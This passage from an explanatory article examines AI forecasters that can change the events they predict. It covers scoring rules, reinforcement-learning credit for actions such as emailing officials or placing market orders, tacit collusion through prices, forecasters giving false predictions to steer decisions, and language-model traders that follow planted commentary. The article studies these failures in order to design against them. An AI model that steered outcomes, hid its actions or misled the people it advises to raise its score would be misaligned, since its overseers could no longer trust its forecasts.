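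dollars. This always falls as p rises. The email that raises the chance of postponement from 0.5 to 0.8 now reduces the expected payment from $1.25 to $1.04, whereas the news search still adds four cents. A bonus of less than $1 would not be enough in every case, because the forecaster could still profit by turning an almost certain postponement into a certain one.

This protection is expensive. In an "overpayment" result, Shi and his co-authors prove that with n agents, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal Θ(n) times as much as one without that property, so the ratio grows in proportion to n. The bonus example suggests why. An ordinary market can share one fixed subsidy among all its traders, but a bonus that discourages one forecaster from interfering doesn't discourage the next. If the town wanted to protect its vote from all 274 bots in a tournament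 like the one Wilson describes, it would owe $274 in bonuses whenever the vote happened on time, mostly to bots that would never have emailed anyone.

Shi and colleagues also consider principals whose preferences are uncertain and agents who can take only a limited set of actions. They find a larger set of acceptable rules in this setting, but a similar overpayment.

For AI forecasters, the cost may not be the main difficulty, since a developer can award points in training for free. But someone has to decide which outcome is good for each question, including questions about elections, lawsuits and share prices, where users of the same forecaster may want opposite outcomes. The bonus also rewards the forecaster for pushing events toward the approved outcome. If an email would cut the chance of postponement to 0.2, sending it raises the expected payment from $1.25 to $1.64.

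Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a related approach for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. An expert rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason to recommend the action with the most predictable result. According to Hudson, their solution is to reward the expert in proportion to how good the result is for the principal, which also requires a way to measure how good it is.

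### Forecasters who also decide the outcome

The discussion so far has considered one forecaster acting alone. Chakraborty and Das (2014) study what happens when two traders bet on an outcome they also help decide, in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. They give a fuller analysis in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. Their examples include a congressional staffer who bets on a vote and a software engineer who bets on a release date.

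In the model, Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1. Alice trades first in a prediction market that opens at a price of ½, and moves the price to p_A. Bob then either trades, moving the price to p_B, or, with probability π, doesn't trade. Afterwards, both vote 0 or 1 at the same time. The outcome v is the average of their votes, so it can be 0, ½ or 1. A "vote" stands for any contribution to the outcome, such as whether an engineer finishes her part on time. Both traders know how the signals are generated and how likely Bob is to trade, and they can vote either way without penalty.

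Alice always votes in whatever way earns her the most. Bob does the same if he has traded. Otherwise, he votes according to his signal, as he would have without a market.

The market pays each trader for improving the price. Under the quadratic version of its payment rule, a trader who moves the price from p to p′ receives

(p − v)² − (p′ − v)²,

which is the amount by which the new price has a better Brier score than the old one. The analysis also covers logarithmic and spherical rules, which differ in their numbers but lead to the same kinds of behaviour.

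If Alice raises the price above ½, she is paid more when the outcome is higher, so she will vote 1 whatever her signal was. If she lowers it below ½, she will vote 0. Bob can therefore tell from the price how she will vote. His own vote determines the rest of the outcome, so he can choose the outcome, move the price to exactly that value and collect (p_A − v)².

Suppose Alice has raised the price to p_A. If Bob also votes 1, the outcome is 1 and he earns (1 − p_A)². If he votes 0, the outcome is ½ and he earns (p_A − ½)². Whatever his own signal, he earns more by agreeing with her when the price is below 0.75 and by disagreeing when it is above. The threshold is 0.8 for the logarithmic rule and 0.7275 for the spherical one, and the thresholds for a lowered price mirror these around ½.

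Alice trades with this in mind. If Bob is likely enough to trade, she moves the price exactly to the threshold where he is indifferent. In equilibrium, he then votes with her. Under the quadratic rule, she might set the price at 0.75. Bob then moves it to 1, and both vote 1. Together they take the largest possible profit from the market maker, and Alice gets 75% of it. Her share is about 68% under the logarithmic rule and 78% under the spherical rule. She moves the price toward Bob's more likely signal, in case he doesn't trade and votes honestly.

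If Bob is unlikely to take part, Alice does better by setting the price at the average vote she actually expects. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that his signal is 1. Under the quadratic rule, she switches to this strategy only if the chance that he stays out is above about 95%. If it is 97%, she sets the price at 0.86. If Bob does trade, he votes against her because the price is above his threshold.

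A fairly small chance that Bob will trade can be enough for Alice to switch to collusion. In two examples with the logarithmic rule, she switches once that chance exceeds 17% in one and 4% in the other. The threshold depends on the payment rule and on how much she knows about Bob's signal.

The collusive market looks extremely accurate. Whenever Bob trades, the final price equals the outcome exactly, because he has set both. But the final price contains very little of what Alice and Bob knew beforehand. When he stays out, it is just the threshold that Alice chose. In the other equilibrium, her price is a real estimate, and an observer can work out her signal from it if that signal is informative about Bob's.

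These results assume that two people control the whole outcome at no cost. Chakraborty and Das also sketch a version with additional voters who don't trade, and still find two types of equilibrium. Alice and Bob then control less of the outcome, so Bob can only set the price to his best estimate of it. In the collusive equilibrium, whether he agrees with Alice reveals his signal. Chakraborty and Das also mention Augur, a prediction market where participants called reporters vote on how questions resolve and can bet on those same questions. Traders there would be changing the resolution rather than the event.

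No AI forecaster described so far controls half of a council vote, but the example is relevant to AI because Alice and Bob communicate only through the price. Many AI forecasters read market prices. If several of them could also affect an event, one could place an order and the others could infer from the price which way to push the event, without any message or agreement between them.

There is evidence that traders respond to incentives like these when influencing the outcome costs little. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied Polymarket contracts that pay $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. A trader who holds a contract can try to influence the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closes. After the contracts launched in February 2026, net orders on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds rose by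 about half, and part of the resulting price movement then reversed. Dai, Jia and Yu classed about 1,600 windows with unusually large final orders as manipulated. When the final orders in these windows went against a side that market prices had implied was at least 90% likely to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

The study identified 821 accounts that earned $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others. It selected them by their profits, so their intentions are an inference, and the data don't show whether a person or a program was trading. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds. A correct bet still paid $1, but a last-second push on the price had much less effect on the result. The accounts that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated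 windows in the 79 days before the change. The same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

Those traders often profited by overturning a nearly certain result. A plain Brier score would discourage this, because lowering a probability from 0.95 to 0.65 has an intervention term of −0.18. The traders gained because their profits depended on being right when the market was wrong, and competing forecasters are in a similar position.

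### Scoring forecasters against each other

In zero-sum scoring, each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rivals' average score, so one can gain only if another loses. Hudson proposes this to stop forecasters from steering the people they advise. In one of the paper's examples of such steering, a hospital must choose which patients receive extra care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the patient goes without care and 0.16 if the patient receives it. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by falsely predicting that care would raise the chance of death above 90%. The hospital then withholds care, so the false prediction is never tested.

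This incentive disappears with two forecasters and zero-sum scores, because an event that is easier to predict improves both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the hospital acts on the more favourable of their two predictions for each option, the hospital chooses its preferred option in every equilibrium. Both forecasters also report honestly on that option, because if one lied about it, the other could win by telling the truth. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that don't depend on which outcomes are good, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

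The paper tests the idea on neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary accuracy score learned to influence which action was chosen. They became better at predicting the result of the chosen action, but worse at predicting the results of all the actions taken together. Networks trained on zero-sum scores became more accurate on both measures, and the simulated decision maker got better results. Zero-sum training also reduced this influence in networks that had already learned to exert it.

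Hudson's forecasters can only report, but the same scoring also works in the council example, where the forecasters can act. The argument below extends the paper's argument and is not one of its results.

Suppose one forecaster emails the clerk and raises the chance of postponement from 0.5 to 0.8. If its rival knows about the email and its effect, both say 0.8, and the difference between their scores is zero. Neither gains, just as Hudson's argument would suggest. But if the rival doesn't know, it says 0.5 and expects to score 0.25, while the first forecaster expects 0.16. The sender gains 0.09 and the rival loses as much. In general, a secret action gains

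(pₐ − p₀)² + Var(q).

The information term is unchanged, but the intervention term is now a square, so it is never negative. Secretly lowering a probability from 0.95 to 0.65 now gains 0.09 instead of losing 0.18. Zero-sum scoring against an uninformed rival therefore rewards any change to the event, including changes that make it less predictable.

A rival that only suspects an email can't fully protect itself. If it thinks there is an even chance that the first forecaster has emailed the clerk, its best forecast is 0.65. The first forecaster then gains 0.15² = 0.0225 by emailing, and would gain the same amount by not emailing and forecasting 0.5. It would gain more by not emailing if the rival thought an email was more likely than not, and more by emailing if the rival thought one was less likely than not. In equilibrium the first forecaster emails half of the clerks at random, and gains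 from being the only one who knows which half.

Forecasting contests already use relative scores of this kind. Sempere and Lawsen describe platforms that compare each person's Brier score with everyone else's, and warn that this discourages sharing information and rewards misleading others. A forecaster that can act has the same reason to hide its actions.

Organisers could require forecasters to disclose their research, but the details matter. If the rival sees both the email and the reply, the two will make the same forecast and neither gains anything. That removes the reward for interference, but also the reward for finding things out. If the rival learns only that the email was sent, and knows its average effect, it will say pₐ. The sender's expected gain is then

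Var(q),

which is the information term alone. A news search would still earn 0.04, and the unanswered email would earn nothing.

How well this works would depend on how accurately the rival estimates the email's effect. If the rival thinks the email raised the chance to 0.7 when the true figure is 0.8, the sender still gains 0.1² = 0.01, even though it learned nothing from the email. Disclosing the email also wouldn't fix the case in which the mayor settles the matter that afternoon, because the rival still wouldn't know what the mayor decided. The sender would still gain 0.25, all of it from a decision that its own email caused.

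## Training rules for systems that choose their own searches

A score affects a forecaster's later behaviour only if somebody uses it to adjust the forecaster. Many developers now do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the steps in its better attempts more likely. If the task includes research, those steps include the searches. Whether such training could teach a forecaster to change events depends mainly on whether the events are already over.

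The training runs described below are direct evidence of how developers train AI forecasters, but the developers did not look for observer effects in any of them. Claims about what training might teach a forecaster with more powerful tools are theoretical.

### How credit reaches a search

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ, such as the negative of its Brier score. The training program subtracts the group's average reward to get the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ. It then makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies that search queries count as the model's own actions and receive this credit, while the text the search engine returns does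 not. The program doesn't work out which query helped, so if an attempt with three searches and an email ends in a good forecast, the email gets as much credit as the forecast.

This is enough to shape how a model does research. *ReSearch* (2025) taught models to search Wikipedia as they reasoned by rewarding the final answer and its format, with no examples of good searches. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) found that training cut a forecaster's search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, partly because the model stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing useful. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested evidence gathering and forecasting separately, by having models forecast from each other's evidence, and found that training had improved both.

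Suppose a forecaster makes four attempts at the stadium question before the vote. In one attempt, it sends the email that sets off a review, and it forecasts the resulting 0.8 chance of postponement. In the other three, it emails nobody and forecasts 0.5. All four attempts are scored on the same outcome because there is only one council. On average, the attempt with the email scores −0.16 and the others score −0.25. The group average is −0.2275, so the attempt with the email has an advantage of 0.0675, and training makes such emails more likely.

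That figure is three quarters of the 0.09 that a secret email gained under zero-sum scoring. With G attempts in a group,

Aᵢ = (1 − 1/G) × (Rᵢ − the average reward of the other attempts),

so GRPO is a form of zero-sum scoring in which the forecaster competes against copies of itself. It gives no credit for influence that the forecaster doesn't anticipate. If all four attempts say 0.6 and one email unknowingly raises the chance to 0.63, all four earn the same reward and the email gains nothing. A method that compared each attempt with the average over other questions would credit the email with the full improvement of 0.006. But GRPO does reward influence that the forecaster allows for in its forecast. Once the model sends the email in every attempt and always says 0.8, the advantage disappears, but by then it has the habit and nothing in the training discourages it.

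### Past questions and live questions

If the council voted last year, no email can change the result. The intervention term is then zero, and the model can raise its score only by learning more or by making better use of what it knows. This holds even when the model can search the live web. Afifi and colleagues trained on resolved Polymarket questions with live web search, so their model's requests could reach real websites but couldn't change the answers that determined its reward. A frozen corpus adds a further restriction, because no request leaves the developer's computers.

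Ye and colleagues prove that on past questions, maximising the expected score is equivalent to closing two gaps. The information gap is the loss from missing evidence that was available on the forecast date. The reporting gap is the loss from misjudging the evidence the model did find. Their proof compares the model's score with a best possible score that the model's actions can't affect. On a live question, however, the stadium email also raises the best possible score, from −0.25 to −0.16 if there is no other evidence. The model could then score higher without closing either gap.

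The answers to past questions are already on the web, and a model can score well by finding them, so Afifi and colleagues put three layers of filtering between their model and the search results. Nobody can look up the answer to a live question in advance, which Han and colleagues give as one reason for using live questions. But switching to live questions also makes it possible for the model to influence the outcome.

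Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system collects questions at 20:00 each day about events due to resolve the next day. The model makes four attempts at each of 500 questions and has to search the web at least once per attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. It discards questions whose answers it can't retrieve, which made up about 36% of the total over five days. Eight days of this training improved the accuracy and calibration of three small models.

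This loop would have rewarded a model for interfering with an event, or with the source that settles it, only if the change came within about a day. The models had almost no way to do this, because their only tool was a Google search interface. One of the example questions is about the highest temperature in Dallas, which a search can't change.

### What published systems trained on

FutureWorld is unusual. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. The prompt already contained news headlines, and the model's only action was to state a probability. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also scores predictions retrospectively and leaves fully online training to future work.

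*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 generated questions and 2,000 resolved ones from Metaculus. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, describes the offline news corpus that supplied both the generated questions and the evidence. On open-ended questions, the model earned an extra point for a correct answer. With a similar bonus on a live yes-or-no question, the forecaster would gain 0.39 from the stadium email instead of 0.09, because it would also be right 80% of the time instead of 50%.

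Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes an earlier Mantic system with separate research and prediction phases. According to Han and colleagues, the research took place before training. Mantic's later agent chose its own searches but ran them on stored copies of sources. Han and colleagues also describe UniPat AI's forecaster Echo, which trains on live questions. Echo's rewards come from a rubric that scores its research process, so changing an event wouldn't raise them.

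| System | Questions | Evidence during training | Do searches earn credit? | Could changing the event raise the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Resolved and synthetic | Headlines in the prompt | No | No |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Past events | Offline news corpus | No | No |
| Mantic's earlier system | Resolved | Research done beforehand | No | No |
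| UniPat's Echo | Live | The model's own research | Yes, through a rubric | No |
| Han and colleagues | Live | Live web search | Yes, through outcomes | Yes |
| Afifi and colleagues | Resolved | Filtered live web search | Yes, through outcomes | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Resolved | Stored news, limited by date | Yes, through outcomes | No |

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that excludes all feedback from consequences in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, a research organisation that is building the system under the name Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who is playing for Brazil and wants to predict the result of the match. The player can predict a defeat and then throw the game to make the prediction come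 true.

The design separates a predictor, which only gives probabilities, from a scaffold, which acts. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset in which some records are facts, such as a measurement or the output of a program, and others record only that somebody said something. The clerk's email would go in as "the clerk wrote on 29 June that the vote would go ahead", which leaves open whether it will. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and this dataset. An objective J measures how far the predictor is from that target and is zero only when the two match.

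The central rule is consequence-invariant training, which means that the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not reward or penalise a predictor for what its answers cause once people use them. This excludes reinforcement learning on live outcomes, and also some common practices. For example, a developer who enters several versions of a forecaster in a live tournament and keeps the winner would break the rule, even if every version had learned only from old data.

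The predictor can still learn about consequences. It has to answer questions about what would happen if the scaffold released a particular forecast. Developers can also add later observations to the dataset and train a new predictor, which might learn that emails to clerks make postponements more likely. But no predictor would get credit for an email that had this effect.

Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping two equally likely outcomes. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker toward +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it toward −5. It could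 still steer the marker toward zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that its exact relationship to the plainer rule is unsettled.

The scaffold has to make its choices by explicit, audited criteria. Before it releases an answer, it uses the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate the chance P of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, log(P/(1 − P)), by at least a threshold α. For example, raising P from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

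This check comes too late for an email that the scaffold sent during its research. The scaffold could run a similar comparison before each tool call, though. If it asked about the postponement instead of a harm, the difference between the two probabilities would be the predictor's estimate of the email's observer effect. Bengio and colleagues mention checking candidate actions in this way, but their main safety theorem covers only released answers. It states that

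P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal points toward those errors. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. And one email that shifts a council vote takes no coordination, so the theorem offers little protection against it.

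### Conditions on using tools

An appendix to the paper answers the objection that a system has to gather its own information to be competitive. It allows tool use under three conditions, which the council case can illustrate.

- **A call must reduce the error on the current query.** The email that sets off a review but gets no reply would fail, because it gives the predictor nothing to work with.
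- **The result must enter the predictor only as conditioning information.** The clerk's reply becomes part of the question, and the predictor states the chance of postponement given that reply. Its weights don't change.
- **The calls must not train the predictor to steer the world.** A developer who rewarded the predictor for the accurate forecast that followed the email would break this condition.

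The appendix also allows a learned component to choose the calls, provided that its measure of success is a better J rather than some effect in the world. Reinforcement learning on resolved questions comes close to this, because better searches can raise the score but interfering with events can't. But Afifi and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, train a single model to search and forecast, whereas Bengio and colleagues keep the acting outside the predictor. FutureWorld rewards a single model based on outcomes that follow its own searches, and the third condition excludes this kind of feedback.

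Bengio and colleagues place agents with tools beyond the scope of their paper and don't claim to have solved the problem for forecasters that act. They warn that training the predictor through its own interactions, with feedback on what happened next, would bring back the selection pressure their design is meant to exclude.

### Pressure to use live feedback

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system averages over both and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. Such a forecaster might give the stadium vote a probability of 0.5 and keep that estimate unless its scaffold looked for more evidence. A competitor that emailed the clerk might find out the answer.

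Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs limited to computation and advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act and learn from the results. If so, developers will want the second kind. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool that has to find the best plan may give itself an active role in it, because it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. For example, a forecaster that had to recommend a way to settle the stadium question might recommend that somebody give it an email account so that it could help settle the question itself.

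Some of the training results support Gwern's view. Afifi and colleagues report that Mantic's training added 7 points to a Metaculus score when the model had research to read, and 3 points when it didn't. In their own project, training with search reduced the average calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The gain in overall accuracy was less impressive. Their trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. The questions were hard because the researchers chose ones on which the market was undecided and hid the market price.

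But these gains came from resolved questions, so a developer can teach a model to search better without rewarding it for changing an event. That is a good reply to Gwern about searches and page loads. None of these projects compared training on live questions with training on resolved ones for the same model, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by avoiding live feedback.

The reply is much weaker for messages. An archive contains what the newspapers published last June, but not how the clerk would have answered an email that nobody sent. To learn which emails get useful replies, a forecaster needs real recipients and open questions, or a good simulation of them. Market orders raise the same difficulty, because a price history doesn't show how other traders would have reacted to an extra order. The case for live training is therefore strongest for the actions that are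 most likely to change events. GRPO would also multiply those actions, because it needs several attempts at each question. The clerk could get four emails under FutureWorld's settings and eight under those of Afifi and colleagues.

### Behaviour that training never tested

Training on resolved questions neither rewards nor discourages interference. A model that looks for evidence and a model that seeks a high score by any available means can behave identically on past questions and earn identical rewards, because looking for evidence is the best way to score well on those questions if the filters work. The two might behave very differently with an email account and a question about next week, because the second model could then try to influence the outcome.

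Bengio and colleagues would reply that without a signal favoring interference, it could arise only by accident, and that elaborate harmful plans rarely do. Their argument is more convincing for a plot that requires thousands of consistent lies than for a tendency to send pointed emails. It also assumes that their predictor starts from random weights, whereas the forecasters in *FutureWorld*, *AlphaBet* and *Do Your Own Research* all started as language models trained on human writing. That writing contains many examples of people asking questions to get something done.

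Strictly, consequence-invariant training forbids developers from testing finished models on live questions and discarding any that change events. Doing so would select predictors by their effects, even though the aim is harmlessness. Developers who use this training therefore have to build protection against changing events into the scaffold.

### Side effects of an honest question

A forecaster that acts only to get information can still change the event. An email to the clerk could satisfy all three conditions in the appendix and still prompt her to check the notice period, because the conditions restrict only why a system makes a call and what training does with the result.

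A scaffold could reduce such effects by choosing the least intrusive source. If the town posts its public notices online, the forecaster can read the notice without asking the clerk. The scaffold could also block any call whose predicted effect on the event exceeds a limit. But that requires a predictor that can estimate small effects of unusual actions, and a dataset might include thousands of council votes without recording what happened after a stranger emailed the clerk. Collecting that evidence would take a large experiment. Detecting a rise in the event's probability from 30% to 33%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, would require about 3,800 towns that got the email and as many that didn't.

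## Experiments and simulations with market orders

An experiment on market orders is far easier to run than one on emails to town clerks. Thousands of prediction markets are open at once and publish their prices, so a researcher can buy a few contracts and watch how the price responds. Economists have done this with their own money. Others have simulated markets in which some or all of the traders are language models. Nearly all of these studies measure prices, and none shows an AI forecaster changing a real event through an order.

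### How far an order moves the price

The price impact of an order is the change it causes in the market price. In many small markets the other side of every trade is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price given by a formula. A common formula is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use for a simulated market. If traders hold x "yes" shares and y "no" shares, the rule computes

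C = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)),

and a buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a "yes" share is

p = e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)).

The number b sets the depth of the market. Begin and colleagues use b = 100.

Suppose the market on the stadium vote works this way and stands at 0.50, with no shares sold. The AI forecaster buys 20 "yes" shares to see how other traders respond. C rises from 69.31 to 79.81, so the shares cost 10.50, and the price moves to 0.55. If the chance of postponement is one half, the shares are worth 10 on average, so the forecaster loses 50 cents on average in exchange for whatever it learns. The same order would move the price only to 0.505 if b were 1,000, but to 0.88 if b were 10.

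### Mistaking one's own order for news

Two hours later the forecaster checks the market again and finds a price of 0.55. If its scaffold kept no record of the order, the new price looks like evidence that other traders have learned something, although nobody else has traded. If the forecaster adopts that price, its forecast will be five percentage points too high. On one question the harm is small, since its expected Brier score rises only from 0.25 to 0.2525.

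Repetition makes the error much worse. Under this rule, every 20 "yes" shares bought add 0.2 to the log-odds of the price, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the forecaster's own research justifies a probability of 0.55, which is a log-odds of 0.2, and it buys until the price reaches 0.55. It then treats that price as independent evidence from other people, adds the market's 0.2 to its own 0.2, and raises its forecast to 0.60. It buys another 20 shares, reads the new price and revises its forecast again. After ten such purchases the price is 0.88, and the whole increase comes from one piece of evidence that justified 0.55.

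A forecaster that remembers its order can correct for it by subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds of any later price. If the market price is 0.57 on Friday, the corrected price is about 0.52. This correction is right only if the other traders would have placed the same orders anyway. Some may have bought because the price rose, or sold because they thought it had risen too far.

The correction also fails when several copies of a forecaster trade without knowing about each other. If ten copies each buy 20 shares, the price reaches 0.88. Each copy subtracts the effect of its own order and concludes that other people's evidence supports 0.86. Ignoring prices would avoid this mistake, but prices are among the most useful things a forecaster can read, as the gain in Murphy's tests showed.

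### When the event moves as well

In the simplest case, an order moves only the price. The council doesn't follow the prediction market, so the vote is as likely to be delayed as before. The observer effect is zero, but the order has made the price a worse guide for everyone who reads it.

Some questions, however, ask about the market price itself. Suppose the question is whether the stadium contract will trade above 0.52 at noon on Friday. If Friday's price without the order is normally distributed around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance is 25%. If the order shifts the whole distribution up by five points, the chance rises to 84%, even if nobody notices the order or reacts to it. The traders who pushed Bitcoin's price just before their Polymarket contracts settled exploited a question of this type.

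An order can also change an event because someone acts on the price. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, notes that managers, investors and regulators learn from market prices and use them in their decisions. A mayor who sees the stadium contract rise might decide that people now expect a delay and stop lobbying for the vote. The order then works much like a published forecast, except that it reaches the public before the forecaster has settled on a number. The effect depends on how much of the price change remains when the mayor looks and how strongly the mayor responds. If three quarters of a five-point change remains, and each remaining point raises the chance of postponement by 0.1 percentage points, the observer effect is just under 0.4 percentage points. Researchers have measured how long price changes last, but know much less about how people respond to them.

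### Random bets on 817 markets

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Rasooly and Rozzi ran it on Manifold, a site where users write most of the questions and trade in a currency called Mana. Traders could not cash out Mana, but could donate it to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until each market's price rose five percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until each price fell five points, and did nothing in the third. They excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those where the bet would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

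The bets opened a gap of ten points between the "yes" and "no" groups, which other traders closed only partly.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The 60-day figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. The researchers chose the direction of each bet at random, so the bets contained no information about the events. Two months later, the prices still partly reflected these random bets, so they were not a pure measure of the crowd's opinion.

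Prices recovered faster where traders could consult another forecast. A week after the bet, other traders had closed 47% of the gap in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, against 23% in the rest. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders. Other traders had closed 33% of the gap in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in markets with fewer. Most of these differences are significant only at the 10% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign the characteristics at random, so the number of traders may not have caused the faster recovery.

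Their model offers an explanation for the persistence. Each trader starts with a private belief π and, on seeing the price p, moves to

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ is the weight given to the price. With λ = 0, the traders in a simulated market of eleven people sell into a price that has jumped from 0.50 to 0.55 and undo about 40% of the change. They stop there because they are risk-averse and have limited funds. With λ = 1 they believe whatever the price implies, and it stays at 0.55. This is awkward for a forecaster that places an order in order to learn how sure the other traders are. A price that holds might mean that they agree with it, or that they have copied it.

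An older experiment, described by Rasooly and Rozzi, had a different result. The economist Colin Camerer bet on random horses at racetracks and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races are frequent and the bettors probably agreed more closely on what the odds should be, which in the Manifold model makes a price harder to shift.

The effect also persisted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. The average bet cost $15.72. The resulting eight-point gap between the two groups shrank over the six days of complete data, but prices in the "yes" group were higher on every day. The gap appeared to shrink faster than in the full sample of the main experiment, but the follow-up's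 sample was too small to establish this.

The main experiment also provides a little evidence about events. By day 60, 46 of the markets had resolved. Their prices were 8.6 points higher in the "yes" group than in the "no" group, with a standard error of 18.3 points. This result is compatible with either no effect on outcomes or a very large one, and an observer effect of three points would have been too small to detect.

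Records of ordinary trading suggest that much of an order's effect on the price usually lasts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) estimates how prices respond to orders in 6,223 markets. In the median market, a typical burst of orders shifts the price permanently by 0.15 points, and about 45% of the movement after a trade is permanent. The method attributes the permanent part to information because it assumes that traders would reverse a price change that carried none. The Manifold bets show that this assumption can fail. Estimates of impact also depend on technical choices. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports that, in noisy Polymarket markets, changing the interval between price samples changed Kyle's λ, a standard measure of price impact, by orders of magnitude.

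### A simulated whale

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with 100 ordinary bettors and one very rich trader, a "whale", who permanently overvalues the contract. At each of 100 steps, the bettors receive a noisy signal of the true state of the race, revise their valuations and place orders. The price then moves in proportion to net demand divided by total order volume.

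If the bettors are unbiased and don't copy the price, the price settles at a distance from the truth given by

price error = whale's share of the capital × error in the whale's valuation.

A whale that has 40% of the money and values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents holds the price at about 54 cents. In the simulations, a whale needed roughly 40% of the capital to cause a meaningful error. Well-informed bettors profited from the distortion, which gave them a reason to trade against it.

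By this rule, a forecaster with 1% of the capital and the same overvaluation would move the price by a tenth of a point. Yet Rasooly and Rozzi moved real prices by five points for $2 or less, and most of the change remained a month later. Attention probably explains the difference. Everyone in the simulated market gets new information about the truth at every step. The average Manifold market in the main experiment had only 27 traders when the bet was placed, and those that resolved early had about 136 trades in their lifetime. A market on a town council's vote would be more like the Manifold markets than the simulated one.

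Smart and colleagues also let the bettors move their valuations toward the market price. Such a bettor partly copies a price that its own orders helped to set, so it mistakes the effect of those orders for new information. After a shock from a whale with 30% of the capital, small or moderate copying had little effect on the price's recovery. When bettors copied the price completely, the error faded more slowly and the price oscillated.

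### Markets of language models

Other traders will increasingly be language models too, and researchers ran several simulations of markets with such traders in 2026. In all of them, they fixed the true answer or value in advance, so the traders could affect only the price.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated trading in a single asset whose true value jumps from 100 to 120 and later falls to 90. Between 0% and 100% of the traders were language models and the rest traded at random. After each round the price changed by

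δ × (net orders / number of traders),

where a small δ represents a deep market. The language models saw an estimate of the true value and traded toward it. The larger their share, the more closely the price tracked the truth. When they made up the whole market, the average error was between 1.33 and 2.10, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every model the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. Now the error grew with the share of language models, and in a market made up only of them it reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly reflects the models' obedience. Still, it shows why a forecaster should be careful about treating agreement among AI traders as confirmation, since they may all have read the same thing.

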